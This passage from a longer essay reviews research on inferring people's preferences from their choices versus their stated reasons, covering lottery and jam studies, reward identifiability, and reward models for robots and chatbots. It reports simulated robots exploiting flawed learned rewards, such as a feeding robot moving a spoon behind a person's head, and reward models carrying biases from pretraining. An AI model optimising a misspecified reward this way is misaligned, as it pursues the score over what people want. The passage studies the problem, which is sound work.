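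Fuławka and colleagues typically found seven reasons in each explanation, and the option that most of those reasons favoured was the one the person had chosen 95% of the time. They treat this as evidence that the reasons probably reflect how people decided. But people who invent reasons after choosing will also invent ones that favour the option they chose, so people who defended a photograph they had never picked would do well on the same test.

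Predicting choices from other explanations is harder. The researchers counted how often each reason came up for a problem, then used those counts to predict choices they had held back. They compared the results with prospect theory, the classic account in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains and misjudge small probabilities.

| Method | Held-out choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Reasons reported for the same problem | 76.3% |
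| Prospect theory, with its published 1992 settings | 74.8% |
| Prospect theory, fitted to these participants | 73.1% |
| Reasons reported by the same person for other problems | 65.1% |

The reported reasons predicted choices better than prospect theory did. The researchers also built profiles from choices alone, by counting every reason consistent with what people picked. These profiles did just as well when predictions were based on how other people had answered the same problem, so the explanations don't account for the advantage over prospect theory. The explanations helped most, by 3.5 points, when the researchers used a person's own record, which predicted choices poorly with or without them.

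The explanations shortened the list of candidate reasons. Profiles based on choices spread their weight over the equivalent of about 40 of the 47 reasons, while those based on explanations used about 25 and predicted at least as well. This is the study's clearest sign that explanations contain information that choices lack, since many of the extra reasons fitted the choices only by coincidence. Some of the extra reasons may still have influenced people's choices without being mentioned.

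People who reason aloud before choosing can't be justifying a decision they have already made. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used lottery choices from 72 people who had done this. A language model wrote small programs to reproduce each person's choices, with or without the transcript of their reasoning. The transcripts improved the fit to held-out choices for 60% of people. They also changed the type of program that fitted best for 69%, often to one that works out what each lottery is worth before comparing them, instead of comparing them directly.

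The second figure needs a comparison because programs based on so few choices may be unstable, and a fresh search without the transcripts might also have changed the type for many people. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, an earlier preprint, draws on 44,038 transcripts and reports better predictions than classic models of choice. However, a transcript can reveal the choice that follows it, as when someone says she would hate to go home with nothing and then takes the sure prize.

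He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, made a more direct comparison for chatbot answers. They had 32 trained annotators pick the better of two answers or declare a tie, then watch a replay of their session and talk through their reasons. Language models predicted each annotator's other judgements from up to eight earlier ones. Adding the annotator's spoken reasons raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% for judgements of harmlessness, and from 50.1% to 53.7% for judgements of helpfulness.

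These gains are small, and the reasons took roughly five times as long to collect as a log of people's clicks. More judgements wouldn't have been a good substitute, though, since going from four examples to eight raised accuracy by 0.3 points for harmlessness and not at all for helpfulness. The predictions also didn't reliably beat always guessing each person's most common label. So the reasons contained information that the choices didn't, but these models could make only limited use of it.

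### When the question changes the answer

Asking people for reasons can change the preferences they report, a drawback that watching their choices doesn't have. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate brands of strawberry jam and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts than students who only rated the jams. Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, a blog post that relays the experiment from a popular book, gives the second group's correlation with the experts as 0.55.

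A second study by Wilson and Schooler found a similar effect when 243 students chose college courses. Some students analysed their reasons, and they seemed to focus on poor criteria and choose by them. Others rated every attribute of every course and came to see the courses as more alike. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

Direct replications of the jam study, successful or failed, are hard to find, and its 49 students are too few to establish the size of the effect. Agreement with experts is also a questionable standard for judging someone's taste in jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a change of attitude needn't be harmful and that the new attitude might even be better informed, but they argue that the change can have bad consequences.

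The change is a problem for an analyst even if it is for the better. As with the swapped photographs, a student who had been choosing jams by taste may start choosing by texture after saying she likes one for its texture.

This could have happened in the experiments on films and dilemmas, where people read statements about themselves between choices. Someone who has just agreed that she prioritises moral integrity may try harder to choose in line with it in the next dilemma, which would make her edits look more predictive than they were. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so comparing how the groups chose between the same options would reveal any such change in their choices.

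Fuławka and colleagues checked whether writing explanations had distorted people's lottery choices. They compared the percentage of people choosing each lottery with the percentages in a large earlier study that used 16 of the same problems, and found a correlation of 0.87. That rules out a drastic change, but the percentages typically differed by 11 points. A group that chose without explaining would have been a better comparison.

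The wording and setting of the question can also change which reasons people give. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate how harmful ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender were, and to explain each rating. Before they began, 60 had a short conversation with a language model about their own experience. The model turned the conversation into a first-person story that they could reread while they worked. The other 44 went straight to the posts.

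The researchers classified 240 explanations from 24 of these people:

| What the explanation did | Without the conversation | With the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the writer's own experience, group or knowledge of such talk | 20.8% | 50.8% |
| Relied only on the literal wording | 40.8% | 12.5% |
| Committed to a single reading of the post | 64.2% | 70.8% |
| Acknowledged several possible readings | 16.7% | 16.7% |

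People's reasons changed far more than how firmly they committed to a reading. Their verdicts also changed, with the average harm rating across all 104 people rising from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale and the share of posts rated "clearly harmful" rising from 9.5% to 17.3%.

Munir and colleagues think the conversation brought to mind real knowledge that people hadn't been using. They accept that people may also have given higher ratings because they thought the researchers wanted them, but point out that people disagreed more after the conversation, whereas pressure towards one answer should have made them agree. That is a fair reply about the ratings, but it doesn't rule out a similar problem with the explanations. People who had just spent five turns discussing their lives, and had the story beside them, could easily have cited their experience to explain a judgement they would have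 made anyway.

An analyst who checked an inferred criterion against these explanations could therefore get a different result from each group. Among people who went straight to the posts, a rule about a post's wording would match twice as many explanations as a rule about personal experience, but among those who had talked first, it would match only a quarter as many.

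## Do inferred criteria decide new cases as the true reasons would?

An analyst who has fitted weights to the woman's choices between flats will normally test them on choices he kept back. But if every larger flat on her list was also brighter by the same amount, so were the larger flats in the pairs he kept back. Weights on size and light of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) then predict all those choices equally well, so he can't tell from the test which would predict her choices between flats where size and light don't increase together.

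Suppose she cares only about light, but the analyst infers that she cares only about size. When one flat is one unit larger and one unit brighter than the other, he predicts that she will take it and is right 73% of the time, the best anyone could do given the noise in her choices. When one flat is one unit larger but one unit darker, he still predicts that she will take it, but is right only 27% of the time.

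More data of the same kind wouldn't protect him. Even when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, Pukdee and colleagues guarantee the right probabilities only for the kinds of pairs people compared.

### Choosing a pair that separates two criteria

The table shows how often she would take the first flat in each pair under each set of weights.

| First flat compared with the second | Only size matters (1, 0) | Only light matters (0, 1) | Wants size, dislikes light (2, −1) |
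|---|---|---|---|
| One unit larger, one unit brighter | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| One unit larger, one unit darker | 73% | 27% | 95% |
| One unit larger, three units brighter | 73% | 95% | 27% |

The large, dark flat is a good test of size against light. It is a weaker test of whether she is indifferent to light or dislikes it, since she would usually take the large flat in both cases. The pair in the last row tests this better. If she dislikes light, the extra brightness lowers the flat's score by 3 points and the extra size raises it by only 2, so she will usually turn down the larger, brighter flat. On average, a choice from this pair gives 1.7 to 2.7 times as much evidence as a choice about the large, dark flat, depending on which criterion is true (measured by the expected logarithm of the ratio between the two predicted probabilities).

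The best pair for comparing two criteria is therefore one where they favour different flats by the widest possible margins. Doubling the differences in the last row would change 73% and 27% to 88% and 12%. But the analyst shouldn't make the differences too extreme, because weights that hold for ordinary flats may not hold for very unusual ones.

### Slippery ground

A criterion can also fail when the available actions stay the same but their results change. Skalse and Abate showed earlier that reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment can disagree completely in another. They give the example of someone walking on a grid of squares. On slippery ground, a step to the right is equally likely to take her to the square on her right, the one above it or the one below it. On dry ground, she always lands on the square she aims for.

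In one pair of reward functions that fits the example, moves to the left earn the negative of what moves to the right earn, and moves straight up or down earn nothing.

| | Landing directly right | Landing diagonally right | Average for a step right on slippery ground | Step right on dry ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second reward function | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

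Both reward functions make her go right on slippery ground, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from any record of her steps there. Once the ground dries, she should keep going right under the first and turn left under the second.

Skalse and Abate's theorem says that such reversals are possible even if the ground changes only slightly, but the rewards then have to be much more extreme. Suppose the chance of landing directly right rises from 33.3% to 35%. A reward of −79 for landing directly right and 41 for landing diagonally would still average 1 before the change and −1 after it. An analyst could reasonably reject preferences that strong as implausible. The theorem is therefore less worrying for small changes than it sounds, but after a large change, plausible rewards can imply different choices.

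Skalse and Abate also show that if two reward functions rank all gambles between complete routes from the same starting point in the same order, the functions can differ only in their unit and by potential shaping. They will then recommend the same behaviour however slippery the ground is, as long as the discount factor stays the same. To learn this ranking, the analyst would have to ask about gambles that the present ground doesn't offer, such as a step directly to the right that is sure to succeed.

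### Robots that learned the wrong criterion

The mathematics shows that an inferred criterion can fail in new cases, but not how often a typical method will choose a criterion that fails. To measure that, researchers need tasks where they know the true criterion. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study that used three such tasks, in which simulated robot arms had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

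The researchers wrote a true reward function for each task and used it to label 52,326 comparisons between pieces of behaviour. They trained a small neural network on these comparisons, then trained a robot to get the highest possible score from the network. As a baseline, they trained another robot on the true reward function.

| Task | Held-out comparisons the network got right | Success of robot trained on the network's scores | Success of robot trained on the true reward |
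|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots had learned to do what the network rewarded, since it scored their behaviour higher than that of the robots trained on the true reward. For feeding, the averages were 277 and 124 respectively.

The feeding robot made much the same mistake as the analyst with the flats. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller distance in front of the mouth meant a closer spoon. The network learned to reward smaller values of this distance, which is negative behind the head, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

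Higher accuracy on similar comparisons didn't reliably lead to better behaviour. When the researchers added errors and other noise to the labels, some networks with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. In another version of the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4% when the network couldn't observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the network needed that information only to infer the criterion.

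This is a harsher test than showing the woman a new flat. A robot that maximises a score will steer towards situations where the score is too high, whereas the analyst's mistakes don't affect which flats come on the market. Chatbot developers also train language models to maximise a reward model's scores, so the harsher test is the relevant one for them.

### Swapping the colours

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* tests new cases more directly, and also whether stated reasons help. In another experiment, besides the one with background colours, the task for simulated robots was to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling, and blue for pushing and placing. The researchers swapped the colours for the test. The table shows how often networks that worked from images gave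 the higher score to the robot that handled the larger cube.

| Task | Original colours, trained on one task | Swapped colours, trained on one task | Swapped colours, trained on all four | Swapped colours, trained on all four with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83.3% | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push | 100% | 61.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Place | 98.0% | 46.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5.3% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

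The average accuracy of networks trained on one task fell from 95% to 32%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had largely learned colour. Training on all four tasks raised the average to about 70%, and adding the reason "the cube is larger" to every comparison raised it to 98.5%.

The method converts the reason into a direction in the space the network uses to represent behaviour. It splits each representation into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training pushes the first part to account for the preference and the remainder to score the same for both robots. Adding the reasons as an extra training target helped less.

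More than half of the improvement came from combining the four tasks, without any stated reasons. The larger cube was always preferred and its colour varied across the tasks, so the comparisons contained enough information to separate size from colour. But a network could still fit them by learning "red for picking, blue for pushing". The repeated reason was evidence that all four tasks shared one criterion. If the larger cube had been red in every task, the network could just as easily have associated the words "the cube is larger" with redness.

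The reasons were also true by design, because a program chose the larger cube and then gave its size as the reason. The researchers acknowledge that real explanations may be unreliable or expensive to collect. However, training didn't need a reason for every comparison. In a version of the picking task without images, training with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons gave 78.3% accuracy with swapped colours, compared with 54.0% for a network trained on that task's choices alone.

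### What a language model adds

Developers usually build reward models for chatbots from a language model already trained on a great deal of text, whereas these small networks were trained from scratch. The earlier training may help a reward model favour size over colour as the more sensible criterion. But its judgments on new cases can then come from the original language model instead of from the people whose choices it learned from.

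In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3.2. They then had the models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, and the Llama-based models to words about individual freedom and achievement. The researchers found the same pattern in ten leading reward models built by others. On average, the ten top-scoring words included five about relationships and none about freedom or achievement for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about freedom or achievement for the Llama-based models.

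During training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Training on another dataset brought the two kinds of model close together only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on a third language model, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

This is a clear case of training that generalises in a way nobody intended. The experiment shows that reward models trained on the same choices can infer criteria that give different answers to a new question, because they started from different language models. It doesn't show that either reward model got people's reasons wrong, since the people behind the data might have said "love", "freedom" or something else. One-word answers are also far from what reward models normally score, although *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect with ordinary answers. Reward models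 scored answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, whatever data they were trained on.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that such models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time across its tests for biases. The tests targeted suspected weaknesses, so the rate for ordinary answers may well be lower.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives little reason to expect a language model to warn an analyst when someone's choices don't settle a new case. When a person's listed preferences left a comparison undecided, the models tested almost never indicated this. Instead, they made an assumption and gave a definite answer.

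Criteria fitted to human choices sometimes hold up in a second setting. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of chatbot answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers. After allowing for length and content, they found that an answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win if its citations were one standard deviation more varied than its rival's, and 3.5 points less likely to win if it had one standard deviation more citations. Both effects had the same direction in a second dataset of 169 comparisons by different people.

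That is encouraging, but Hou and colleagues fitted new weights to the second dataset instead of using the weights from the first to predict its choices. They also had four language models judge the same answers. In the larger dataset, all four favoured varied citations more strongly than people did, with effects of 5.2 to 7.5 points against 1.8. Such a judge can agree with people about which property is good and still pick a different answer when that property conflicts with another.

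### Whether stated reasons work better in new cases

Words can rule out cases that no one has tried, which gives them a big advantage over a fitted criterion. Anyone who hears "bring the food to my mouth" knows that the back of the head won't do. Tien and colleagues' scratching robot kept failing even after they gave the network more data, removed irrelevant information and made the preferences perfectly consistent. Its performance improved dramatically when they added a single yes-or-no feature for whether the robot had scratched the itch. The network already had enough information to work out that feature but hadn't done so. A person who said "I liked that one because it scratched the itch" would have identified the feature directly.

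The reason must also be general enough to decide new cases. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from demonstrations, describes someone who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. A robot may learn to avoid laptops, although the person wants to keep liquids away from anything water could damage. The two rules lead to different actions when the robot carries coffee over a phone or a dry book over the laptop. If the person says only that she doesn't want the cup near the laptop, her explanation doesn't settle either case.

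People also make exceptions that their stated rules leave out. The woman may say she wants light but turn down a very bright flat because its glass wall faces a bus stop. If no such flat was on her original list, neither her stated rule nor her fitted weights will include the exception. If there were several, her choices will contain evidence of the exception even if she never mentions it. An analyst who replaced her choices with her explanation would lose that evidence.

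There is little good evidence on how people's stated rules work in unfamiliar cases. Cash and Oppenheimer found that stated weights predicted which homes people chose a day or two later almost as well as fitted weights did, but the later homes were of the same kind as the earlier ones. The experiments with cubes changed the cases, but used a program's reasons instead of a person's.

Even if a stated reason predicts choices in new cases, it might not explain the original ones, because people may begin to follow a reason they invented. If the woman chose her first flats for their size but starts looking for light after saying she wanted it, her stated reason will predict her next choices better than her original reason will.

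### A direct test

An experiment could separate these possibilities by collecting people's reasons, fitting criteria to their choices and then offering options on which the two disagree. With the flats, it might go as follows:

1. Everyone makes 100 choices between flats in which size and light are strongly but not perfectly correlated.
2. A random half explain what mattered to them and what they would do if size and light conflicted. The other half do an unrelated task.
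3. The researchers record what each person's fitted weights predict for a new set of pairs and, where they have one, what the person's explanation predicts. Strangers who have seen the 100 choices also write explanations, and the researchers record what those predict.
4. Everyone chooses from the new pairs, most of which offer a large, dark flat and a small, bright one. The rest are like the original pairs.

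The most informative people to test would be those who say they chose for light but whose fitted weights favor size. In ordinary tests of self-insight, researchers can't tell whether the person or the model is wrong, but the new pairs would help them decide. If such a person cares about only one of the two properties and the differences are one unit, the kind of flat she picks more often in 11 choices will reveal which property it is about 95% of the time. If she splits her choices evenly, she may care about both equally, in which case both her stated reason and the fitted weights were wrong.

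Comparing people who gave an explanation with people who didn't would show whether explaining changes what people choose. If it doesn't, both groups should choose the small, bright flats about equally often, and the fitted weights should predict their choices about equally well. If the group that explained chooses these flats more often, some of its members have probably started to follow the reason they gave. Comparing how well the weights predict each group's choices also matters, because explaining might push some people towards light and others towards size, leaving the average unchanged.

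The strangers' explanations would show how much the person's own explanation adds. If theirs predict her new choices as well as hers does, the researchers could have learned as much by asking someone else to look at her record. The ordinary pairs would show whether she had become careless or started choosing differently in general.

Chatbot developers could run a tougher version of this test, in which a language model writes answers that score as high as possible on the inferred criterion and as low as possible on the stated reason. Suppose an annotator says she rewards correct answers, but the weights fitted to her choices suggest that she rewards a confident tone. The model could write a confident answer that contains a mistake and a hesitant answer that is correct. The developers would have to point out the mistake before she chose, because otherwise she might miss it and pick the confident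 answer while trying to reward the correct one.

New flats wouldn't distinguish the buyer who wants light for painting from the one who gets gloomy in dark rooms, because both would rank any list of flats the same way. The researchers could instead offer each buyer free use of a bright studio nearby and see which of them would still pay extra for light at home.
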